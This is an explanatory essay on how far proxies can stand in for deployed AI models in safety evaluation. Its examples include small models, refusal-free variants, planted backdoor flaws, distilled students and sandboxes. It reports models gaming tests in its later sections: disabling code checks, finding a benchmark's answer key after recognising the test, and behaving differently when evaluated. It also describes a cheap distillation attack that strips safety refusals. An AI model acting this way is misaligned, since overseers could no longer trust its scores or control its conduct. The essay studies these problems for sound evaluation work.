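Training a large language model is so expensive that developers use small experiments to choose the training data. To find out how often those experiments lead to the right choice, someone has to train the larger model on the rejected data as well. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this at a modest scale in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (individual weights), on each of 25 collections of text. With three random seeds for every combination, this came to 1,050 models.

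The 25 collections form 300 pairs. In about 80% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance, the collection that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

A model with 15% of the parameters takes about 0.15², or 2%, as much computing power to train. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and these models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the total grows with the square of the size. Some of the wrong choices were probably unavoidable, because retraining a 1-billion-parameter model on the same text with a new random seed could shift its accuracy by a couple of points. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through the results at several sizes and extending it to the largest.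 None led to better choices than ranking models of one small size with the same computing power.

The ten tests behind the average varied widely in how predictable they were. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC Prize's games, was predictable from experiments that used about 100,000 times less computing power than the target models. On HellaSwag, experiments were uninformative until they passed a certain size, after which predictions began to improve. This is worrying for safety work because, if a dangerous ability behaves like HellaSwag, two small models that both lack it will look equally safe, regardless of how the full-size models behave.

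A finer measurement than accuracy can help, because accuracy only records whether the right answer came first. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and a better-trained model gives it 20%, but both give a wrong answer 40%, they score the same on that question. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also ranked the small models by the probability they gave to the right answer. On several tests, including HellaSwag and two sets of programming problems, this ranking predicted the winner more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the target's computing power. An evaluator could similarly record the probability of a harmful answer instead of waiting for the model to produce one, though *DataDecide* did not test harmful behaviour.

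The study only supports claims about ranking. A developer who knows which collection gives a better large model still doesn't know how well that model will score. The target models were also small by commercial standards, and multiple-choice accuracy is very different from conduct in a conversation. The 80% figure is good evidence that small experiments can guide the choice of data, but it only weakly supports using GPT-5.6 Luna's results to predict Sol's.

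### Earlier checkpoints

In *DataDecide*, intermediate checkpoints were about as useful as finished smaller models that had used the same computing power, even though a checkpoint shares the final model's size, design and part of its training. The exception was BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, where only intermediate checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves predicted the ranking noticeably better than chance. So for some behaviours, a partly trained copy of the real model may be informative where no small model is, though it costs far more to train.

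But these checkpoints came from a single, steady training process. Before release, developers usually change the kind of training, and they may target the behaviour the evaluator measured. If testers find that a March checkpoint of the lunch model ignores allergies, the developer will presumably train that fault away by May, making the March failure rate out of date. A published success can go out of date too, as when OpenAI's public o3 scored lower on ARC-AGI-1 than the o3 preview had.

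An earlier checkpoint is therefore most useful as a baseline. If the developer runs the same test in March and May with the same prompts and settings, the difference shows whether the training in between helped. The March result alone is a good estimate for May only if two months of training changed nothing relevant, which is unlikely because developers train models to change them.

### Models with the refusals trained away

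A model that refuses to help with a dangerous task may be unable to do it, or able but unwilling. An ordinary test score mixes the two:

score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on the questions it answers

Suppose a model refuses 90% of questions about handling a dangerous virus and gets half of the rest right. Its score is 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which a reader could easily mistake for ignorance. Counting only the answered questions gives 50%, but that isn't a safe estimate either, because those questions were probably the milder ones. A developer can instead train a variant that doesn't refuse, often called a *helpful-only* model, and ask it every question. If the variant gets 70% right, the original model's low score came from its refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

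The 5% is closer to what a casual user would get, and the 70% to what a determined attacker might get after defeating the refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing results both with and without safeguards. It cites with approval the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, which likewise called for separate tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do.

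If the variant succeeds, that is strong evidence that the ability exists in something very close to the product. A failure is harder to interpret, because the extra training might have left some refusals in place or damaged the model's other skills, or the testers may have been bad at getting the best out of it. A failed attempt puts a bound on the danger only if the testers were at least as skilled as the attackers. The extra training can also teach the variant something new. This hardly matters if the weights are public, because an attacker could do the same training. But if the model is available only through an API, an attacker may be unable to repeat the training, and the variant's results will overstate the threat.

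Turning off a filter is different because it changes the system around the model but not the model's weights, as in OpenAI's test of Sol without production safeguards. A model with its filters off can still refuse, so testing it that way may underestimate what it can do.

### Models with planted flaws

Developers want methods that find hidden faults, such as a lunch assistant recommending one restaurant chain whenever the user mentions Thursday. These methods are hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows which faults it has. Researchers can instead train a fault into a model deliberately. Because they know the trigger and the behaviour, they can count how often a method finds the fault and how often it wrongly reports it in models without it.

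If a detector misses a planted flaw, that is useful evidence of its limits. If it finds one, detection is possible at least for flaws made in that way. It is uncertain whether these results carry over to flaws that arise by accident. A researcher might plant a flaw by briefly training the model on a few hundred similar examples, which could leave an unusually distinct trace inside the network. A flaw that develops slowly during ordinary training may be mixed up with much else that the model has learnt.

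A hypothetical example shows why this step matters. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious natural flaw, and that the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If it catches 95% of natural flaws, as it does with planted ones, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 0.6%. If it catches only 30% of natural flaws, the same clean result lowers the chance only to about 7.6%.

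Testing the detector on more planted flaws won't establish whether it can catch flaws that arise in other ways if the same procedure produced all of them. A better test would hold out flaws planted by a quite different method, and a still better one would use flaws that nobody intended. GPT-4o's tendency to reinforce delusions in long conversations is presumably one of these. OpenAI has that model's weights, so it could check whether a detector developed on planted flaws would have caught it.

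### Why average agreement can mislead

A proxy that usually agrees with the original can still lead a developer to the worst choice. Suppose a small model ranks 25 collections of training text in the right order, except that it puts the worst one at the top. Only the 24 pairs that include this collection are wrong, so the small model gets 276 of 300 pairs right, or 92%. That is higher than the 80% in *DataDecide*, but a developer who picks the top-ranked collection gets the worst one. There is no reason to think that *DataDecide*'s small models make this error, but the percentage alone doesn't rule it out.

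*When May a Model Replace the Experiment* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies a problem with surrogate models. Engineers searching for a new material or a better neural network often use a *surrogate* to predict how good each candidate is, because testing every candidate properly would cost too much. The engineers then choose the candidate with the highest predicted score. That score is more likely than most to be too high, because an overestimate helps a candidate come first.

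The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a developer uses a proxy to score 100 possible system prompts for safety, and the proxy's errors average zero, with a typical size of one point. By Ma and Zhao's formulas, the winner's score can be too high by up to 4.3 points on average, and in some cases the average is at least 1.5. Rare large errors are worse. If the proxy badly overrates a fraction p of candidates, the chance that the winner of N is one of them can reach 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1% and 100 candidates, that is 63%.

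A surrogate's average error doesn't show whether the setting it ranks highest will be overrated, because that depends on where the errors lie. Ma and Zhao used the same simple method to train two surrogates to predict how well a medical classifier would work under various settings. On randomly chosen settings, the first surrogate's predictions were too high by more than the allowed margin for 24.7% of settings, and the second's for 25.2%. Each surrogate was then used to pick the highest-ranked setting from pools of 1,000. The first surrogate's pick was never overrated by more than the margin, while the second's always was.

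Their remedy is to audit the surrogate's choices. The auditor lets the surrogate pick a winner from a fresh pool, properly tests only the winner, and repeats. By the rule of three, about 300 rounds without a bad choice are enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the surrogate's choices are bad. The result holds only for that surrogate and that pool of candidates, and the auditor has to start over after any retraining.

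These surrogates predict numbers and don't hold conversations, so the figures don't carry over to language models, but the selection problem does. People who want to misuse a chatbot try many prompts and keep the one that works. If a proxy and a product behave alike on 99% of 10,000 prompts, the remaining 100 could include every prompt that makes the product dangerous. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, can run a version of the same audit by searching for attacks on the proxy and trying the best ones on the product. They should also search the product directly for a while, because a search of the proxy would miss attacks that work only on the product.

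### When answers change the next question

A proxy can also match the original on every question asked separately but diverge from it over a longer interaction. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) came across this in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*. They placed 17 language-model agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read a description of where the others were and chose to move forward, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps took 1,700 calls to the model, so the researchers tried to replace it with a surrogate that predicted the probability of each choice.

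They used three tests, each harder than the last:

1. Can the surrogate predict the model's choices in controlled situations that were not in its training data?
2. Does the training data cover the situations that arise when the agents interact?
3. Can the surrogate take the model's place in new runs, where its own choices produce the situations it meets next?

The researchers built three surrogates, one for each way of describing the positions. All three passed the first test. Two failed the second because the moving agents got into arrangements unlike those in the training data, and the researchers stopped testing those two. The third surrogate predicted "stay" in some arrangements where the language model moved. After correcting this, the researchers compared it with 44 new runs of the real model. Its predictions improved on average, but not for every outcome.

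Most evaluators who check a proxy probably stop at something like the first test, which is reasonable for a model that answers isolated questions. But in a conversation, each reply influences what the user writes next, and an agent's actions change the files or web pages it sees afterwards. Small differences between the proxy and the product can add up, so for chatbots and agents, evaluators need to compare the two over whole conversations or tasks.

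The main experiment also shows that using another company's model as a proxy can lead a developer to choose the worst format for presenting information to the deployed model. When the agents read a short numerical summary of the positions, GPT-5.4 mini's populations gathered at one point on the circle in all 12 runs in which their choices could bring them together. When they read a histogram, they never fully gathered. Claude Haiku 4.5's populations did the opposite when each move was large, gathering in all six runs with either kind of histogram and in none with the summary.

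### Europe's rule on similar models

The EU lets developers rely on a tested model when they release a similar one. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers *systemic risks* from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Under this chapter, companies have less to do for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*.

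*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the rules, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them. This reasoning goes from the strongest model to weaker ones, whereas *DataDecide* went from small models to large ones. For dangerous abilities, going from strong to weak is safer because a weaker model can usually do less. According to *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the Code's text, the company may then skip independent external evaluation of the similar model. It may also be able to skip publishing a summary of its assessment, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

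The reference model has to meet conditions of its own. It must have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, in which case it may never have gone through that assessment. The company must also have enough insight into the reference model, which the Code assumes if the company developed it. That assumption is generous, because Anthropic had full access to Claude in 2025 and still took weeks to find the faults that its users were complaining about. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. If the model later loses its reference status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

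The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The company does not reasonably foresee a materially different scenario in which the risk could arise.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may ignore small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
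3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, safeguards or the like that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

For the second and third conditions, the company must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

The first condition is hard to apply to a small model that is worse than its reference model at everything but runs on an ordinary laptop. A criminal could use it without a provider watching, and could run many copies at once. The Code lists both scalability and the way a company releases a model among the sources of risk, so a careful company should notice the new scenario. However, the condition works only if the company thinks of such scenarios, and the company saves money if it doesn't.

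Refusals can make the second condition give the wrong result. Suppose the new model knows more virology than the reference model but refuses more questions about it. It could score lower even though it is more dangerous when used by someone who can bypass the refusals. Elsewhere, the Code tells companies to give evaluators the resources to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Comparing versions of both models that don't refuse would remove most of the problem.

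Noise can also make the better of two models score lower when a test has only a few hundred questions. A company that takes the required safety margin seriously would need either many more questions than a lightweight benchmark may contain or a result clearly below the reference model's.

Ability scores are also weak evidence of tendencies. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower than Sonnet 4.6 on WinoGrande through the API but was much more sycophantic as a chatbot. Sycophancy isn't one of the Code's named systemic risks, but harmful manipulation is, and a weaker model could be more prone to that too. The Code's third condition covers such a difference only if somebody has measured it.

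That proviso is the main weakness of the third condition, because it limits the condition to differences that the company knows about or has other grounds to suspect. The condition works well for visible changes. When the company compares two models, the Code counts versions with different tools separately, so a developer can't overlook that a small model comes with better software than the reference had in its tests. But a tendency that arose during training could go unnoticed if nobody has looked for it. Independent evaluators would be well placed to find one, yet the rule allows the company to do without them. A modest fix would be to require a short, direct test of the new model's tendencies before granting the exemption.

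### Before the model exists

Before a model exists, its developer can test only proxies, and some decisions can't wait for the model. The developer has to choose the training data before training and should have secure computers ready before there is anything dangerous to steal.

Ma and Zhao's scheme sensibly uses a surrogate to suggest what to try next, but bases conclusions only on real measurements. Bad suggestions then waste effort without making the conclusion false. In one of their searches, good suggestions reduced the number of real tests needed from 204 to 94. When they relied on a poor surrogate without checking its predictions, it predicted a score of 0.43 for a design that actually scored 0.34.

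AI developers can use small models to decide which datasets to drop, which prompts look promising as attacks, and which abilities to watch. They can repeat the important tests on early checkpoints, then on the finished model before claiming that it is safe. It also helps to record the prediction from the proxy, with a margin of error, before testing the finished model, so that the results can show whether it was wrong.

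Forecasts from proxies are also good enough to justify some precautions. Under the Code, companies that use risk levels must estimate when they will have a model above the highest level they have reached, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. If small models suggest that the next large one could be dangerous, the company can tighten its security early, and a false alarm costs it some money. A reassuring forecast doesn't justify skipping the test of the finished model, because by then the company can test that model directly.

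## Distilled models as substitutes for the original

If the company's terms allow it, an evaluator who has no suitable proxy for a closed model can make one by training an open model (the student) to imitate the closed one (the teacher). Whether the student's behaviour is good evidence about the teacher's depends on which of the teacher's traits the student picks up in training.

### How distillation works

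The teacher answers many prompts. For each prompt, the student computes probabilities for the next token, and a formula called the *loss* measures how far they are from the teacher's. The training software adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss. It goes through the whole collection of prompts this way, often several times.

The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the teacher gives option j the probability p_j and the student gives it q_j, then

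KL = Σ p_j × ln(p_j / q_j)

which is zero when the two distributions match. Developers often raise the temperature τ of both models first, which evens out the probabilities, and use τ² × KL as the loss.

Suppose a user with a peanut allergy asks for a lunch recommendation, and only three answers are possible:

| | Noodles | Soup | Satay | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
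| Student before training | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.233 | 1.418 |
| Trained student A | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Trained student B | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0.007 | 0.273 |

Student B recommends satay ten times as often as the teacher, while student A only mixes up two harmless dishes. The loss weights each answer by the teacher's probability, so at temperature τ = 1, B has a lower loss than A. At τ = 4, the teacher's probability for satay rises to about 10%, and B's loss is about 12 times A's. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the student matches the teacher on rare, dangerous answers, especially at a low temperature.

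Outsiders often see only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, but they can train the student to copy sampled answers instead, with −ln q(answer) as the loss. Over enough random samples, this trains the student towards the same target, but the teacher recommends satay only about once in 1,000 samples. If the evaluator always collects the teacher's most likely answer, satay never appears in the training data.

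### Agreement and accuracy

A student can be as accurate as its teacher and still get different questions right, as Singh's compressed models did. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes *fidelity*, how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, from how well the student performs on new data.

The experiments mostly used image classifiers. On handwritten digits, a small student model's predictions matched its teacher's more than 99% of the time once it was trained on enough examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student had the same design as its teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best training method reached 86% agreement.

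Even 86% agreement overstates how much the student learnt from its teacher. Stanton and colleagues also trained students to imitate a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Good classifiers agree on easy pictures whether or not one has copied the other. Evaluators of language models could use the same control. If a student of GPT-6 agrees with GPT-6 on 86% of questions, they could check how often a student of Claude agrees with GPT-6.

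More data did not solve the problem, because the students failed to match the teacher even on their own training images. In a simpler experiment, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The teacher's weights would have given a perfect match, but training reached that solution only when the student started close to it. Agreement jumped to nearly 100% once the teacher's final weights made up about three-eighths of the mixture of weights the student started from, and an outsider who has only the teacher's answers can't create that mixture.

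Later studies also found that distilled models copy the original imperfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that fidelity, or how closely the student matches the teacher, was always below 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. So a student's good test scores don't show that it behaves like the teacher.

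### Students that stop refusing

A student may also learn the teacher's subject knowledge without its safety behavior. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 medical questions from public datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They used 25,000 of the harmless question-and-answer pairs to train Llama 3 8B, a general model, with *LoRA*, a low-compute method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The attack cost about $12.

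They then gave all three models 50 handwritten harmful requests, such as how to forge a medical licence, and later 5,000 generated ones. A classifier judged whether the replies were unsafe:

| | Did not refuse (50 requests) | Unsafe (50 requests) | Unsafe (5,000 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B before distillation | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Student | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

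The student was less safe than both its teacher and the model it started from. The size of the drop is less clear because the teacher's first two figures are hard to reconcile. If Meditron refused 86% of the requests, the classifier must have labelled many of its refusals unsafe.

Jahan and Sun conclude that the medical skill carried over but the safety did not. Their evidence for the skill is weaker, because they measured how similar the student's answers were to Meditron's, not whether they were medically correct. Similarity in meaning, measured by BERTScore, fell from 0.50 for the untrained Llama to 0.42 for the student. Another measure rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35.

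The loss of safety may have little to do with the teacher. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three safety-trained models into smaller safety-trained models from the same families, using ordinary, harmless instructions. They formatted the training text either as plain text or with the markers that separate turns in a chat. For comparison, they also trained the small models on the same data without a teacher. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded, on the test where each chat-format student got worse by the most:

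| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher did about as much damage as distillation. With the same teacher and data, formatting alone moved Gemma's rate from 19% to 51%. An evaluator who distils a closed model and measures the student's failure rate may therefore be measuring the effect of their own training recipe.

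Developers can pass on safe behaviour to a distilled model if they train for it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes student models trained on their teachers' reasoning about safety. How safe the students became depended on the teacher, but larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students.

Companies also distil a large model (the teacher) into a cheaper one (the student) for customers to use. The teacher is then the substitute for the deployed model, and its good safety results don't cover the student. The company has to test the student's refusals again, even if the student scores lower than the teacher on every test of ability.

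### Traits hidden in ordinary data

Leaving harmful material out of the training data doesn't guarantee that the student inherits nothing harmful. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has no apparent connection with it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with open models:

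1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard any answer that contains more than numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a starting model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is that two models that start from the same weights are so alike that training one to copy the other's outputs also tends to move its weights in the other's direction. This can happen even when the outputs are numbers that have nothing to do with cats.

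The effect extends beyond numbers and animals. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that ordinary task answers from teachers disposed to accept or avoid harm shifted their students' behaviour. Much of the influence came from about 2% of the tokens, where the difference in disposition changed the teacher's prediction. Leaving those tokens out of training made the two groups of students behave more alike, but leaving out the same number of other tokens did not. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that harmful tendencies can pass to a student even when the student writes all the training text and the teacher only scores it.

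Researchers disagree about how similar the teacher and student models must be for transfer to occur. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. An OLMo student trained on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen named cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student got better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, though it remained far worse than the teacher. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, did not improve. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that transfer between different models was much weaker but still occurred. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training text, size or design. It used models without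 chat training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, though *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that LoRA was not necessary. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% when tested with an empty one, not far above the 8.9% before training. An evaluator who tested this student without a system prompt could easily have missed the trait.

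The trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on data from teachers with a favourite colour and found that the students also became more likely to name related colours. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used only teachers that favoured something, so they can't show whether the student inherits the preference or just the concept. If a student of the lunch assistant keeps mentioning one restaurant chain, the assistant may favour that chain or a similar one, or the chain may be prominent in the assistant's training for some other reason.

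Most of this evidence suggests that if an outsider distils GPT into Llama, hidden traits will carry over weakly or not at all. OpenAI would have a much better chance of seeing them because it could start the student from GPT's own base model. In either case, failing to find a hidden trait in the student is not good evidence that GPT lacks it.

### Abilities that the student never gets

Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability by *unlearning*, training a model to do badly on one subject while keeping its other skills. The ability often remains in the model, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that a student model trained from scratch on such a model's outputs does not acquire the suppressed ability.

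In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean and a second one on English only. They then trained both the bilingual model and a new network with random weights to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical to its outputs. Both then produced outputs like those of a model that had never been trained on Korean.

The researchers then trained all three models on Korean text for 500 steps. The bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the new network learnt it about as slowly as the English-only model. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. Lee and colleagues also replaced the ideal teacher with models produced by three real unlearning methods. The new networks distilled from these models again relearnt much more slowly than their teachers, though the difference was smaller for one method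 on arithmetic.

Distillation makes unlearning harder to reverse, which helps developers but is a serious problem for an evaluator who tests the student in place of the original. Suppose a company has suppressed its model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, and an evaluator distils that model into a student. The two may respond alike to every ordinary prompt, and the student may resist all attempts to restore the knowledge. But someone who steals the original's weights could recover it with a short round of fine-tuning. Training the student to imitate the original's outputs more closely would not help, because the outputs already match.

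Few outsiders can afford to train a large student from random weights, so most would start from an existing open model, as Jahan and Sun did. If that model's training data covered viruses, the student may correctly answer questions about them that the teacher would get wrong. Testing the open model before distillation helps to identify these false alarms about the teacher.

### Distillation as an audit tool

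Auditors used distillation before chatbots became common. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues examined systems that score how likely someone is to commit a crime or default on a loan. They had records of people, their scores and what happened later, but could not query the systems.

One study trained two simple models on the same records: a student that predicted the system's score and an outcome model that predicted what really happened. In both, each factor, such as age, mainly adds its own amount to the prediction, so an auditor can plot the two amounts on one graph. If the student adds more risk for a certain age than the outcome model does, the scoring system may be treating people of that age too harshly.

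The method worked where Tan and colleagues could check it. One known formula gave three points for a suspicious object, one for signs of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The student model recovered all three weights and gave the other factors no weight. The Chicago police had released 16 factors and said their system used eight of them. The student gave weight only to those eight.

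Distillation worked less well on COMPAS, a secret score for the risk of reoffending. The student's typical error was about two points on a ten-point scale, and more flexible models did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. A statistical test suggested that the records lacked some information that COMPAS used. The student rated African Americans as higher risk than the outcomes justified, and 18- and 19-year-olds as lower risk. Tan and colleagues list several possible explanations for such differences and say that only further testing could decide between them.

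A student distilled from a language model is usually another large network rather than a handful of graphs, so it is much harder to interpret, but it can still provide leads for investigating the original. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that students of models trained to keep a secret admitted it more often than their teachers, but this advantage largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models.

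Like any other proxy, a student needn't be faithful if the evaluator uses it only to decide what to try on the original. Jahan and Sun's results allow a rough check of how useful this is. Of 50 harmful requests, 43 drew unsafe replies from the student and 33 from the teacher. The two received different safety verdicts on 10 requests, so the student must have failed on all 33 requests where the teacher did, plus 10 more. Trying the student's 43 failures on the teacher would therefore have found all 33 of the teacher's. But 77% of those 43 requests would have drawn unsafe replies from the teacher, compared with 66% of requests picked at random, so the student would have saved little effort.

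A student could save much more testing when failures are rare. Suppose the teacher fails on 10 of 10,000 prompts, and the student fails on 200, including 6 of those 10. An evaluator who tries the 200 on the teacher finds six failures, while 200 random prompts would include a failure only about a fifth of the time. The student is a poor copy, with 194 false alarms, but it makes the search 30 times as productive. The evaluator still misses four failures, so even if the teacher had passed all 200 prompts, the result would not have set an upper limit on its failure rate.

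It is uncertain whether real students give such useful leads. Jahan and Sun refined 100 harmful requests against the teacher, and all 100 then worked on the student. They did not test whether attacks carry over from the student to the teacher, which is what an auditor needs.

The evaluator can check a suspicious prompt by sending it to the original model, but checking a suspicion about the original's internal workings would require access to its weights. Lee and colleagues showed that two networks can give almost the same outputs while one retains an ability that the other lacks, so a mechanism found in the distilled model's weights may not exist in the original's.

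## Sandboxed copies and models that recognise a test

A sandboxed copy has the same weights as the original model, so an evaluator doesn't have to ask whether a proxy or a student resembles the original. Only the surroundings differ, but the result can still be misleading if the simulated environment responds differently from the real one, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it.

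### Environment fidelity

*Environment fidelity* is how closely a sandbox's responses match those of the real environment. In the lunch assistant's simulated restaurant, the customer's account is new, so it lacks the two years of orders and saved notes a real account might have. A script plays the customer, who never changes their mind. The simulated bank immediately approves every payment, so the testers never find out whether the assistant pays twice after a timeout.

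A sandbox's fidelity also depends on what the model does in it. A recorded menu works if the assistant only reads it, but not if the assistant asks the restaurant whether the sauce contains peanuts. A sandbox that was good enough for last year's model may be inadequate for a newer one that tries more things. Missing order history may make the assistant look more careless than it is, while a simulated bank that never fails makes it look more reliable.

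### Shortcuts that exist only in the test

A sandbox can also contain ways to succeed that don't exist in real use. Hamin and Edelman (2025) describe how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old test logs for examples. They define *evaluation cheating* as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wants to measure and what the test checks. This includes *solution contamination*, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, and *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

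CAISI used a language model to search the logs, and people then checked every successful case. The software may have missed some, so these figures are lower bounds:

| Test | Shortcut | Share of logs solved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Reading a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
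| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version (known security flaws) | Crashing the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The averages hide differences between models, which NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, breaks down in *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of the 498 SWE-bench tasks by disabling checks or adding special cases for the tests, while the other four models never did. This raised o4-mini's score by one percentage point, which could put it ahead of a better model.

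Whether a shortcut carries over depends on its type. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a new bug can't give it a later version of the code that already contains the fix, so a test success that came from reading the fix isn't evidence of how the agent would do on real work. But a coding agent can disable an inconvenient check in a real company's software just as easily as in a test, so the misconduct might carry over even though the score doesn't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company's own adversarial audits found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress.

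Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one CAISI comparison tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Failed guesses don't change the score, so only someone who reads the logs would know about them.

The effect on scores can be much larger when answers are easy to find. NIST's *Background* cites a Scale AI test in which blocking access to a website that hosts many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench so that agents could install the software they needed. Cutting the connection stops agents from looking up answers online, but it also makes the sandbox less like a programmer's computer. Hamin and Edelman suggest stating clear rules in the prompt instead. That seems sensible, although a model may infer from a rule against looking up answers that it is being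 tested.

Sometimes a model finds the shortcut because it has recognised the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. The questions were oddly specific, and the model inferred that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

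### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

*Evaluation awareness* can mean that a model's internal activity differs reliably between tests and ordinary use. It can also mean that the model writes in its reasoning that it is probably under test, which researchers call *verbalised* awareness. Either kind matters for transfer only if the model behaves differently because of the test. A model may recognise a test, say nothing about it, and behave as it would in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that none of this depends on models being aware in a philosophical sense.

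In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared internal signs that six open-weight models recognised a test with whether the models' output said so. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a real user and one introducing an AI evaluator. They then used the average difference in internal activity between the paired prompts to score how test-like other prompts were, including 100 real user messages and 100 questions from MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer of each network, a random MASK question scored as more test-like than a random user message over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

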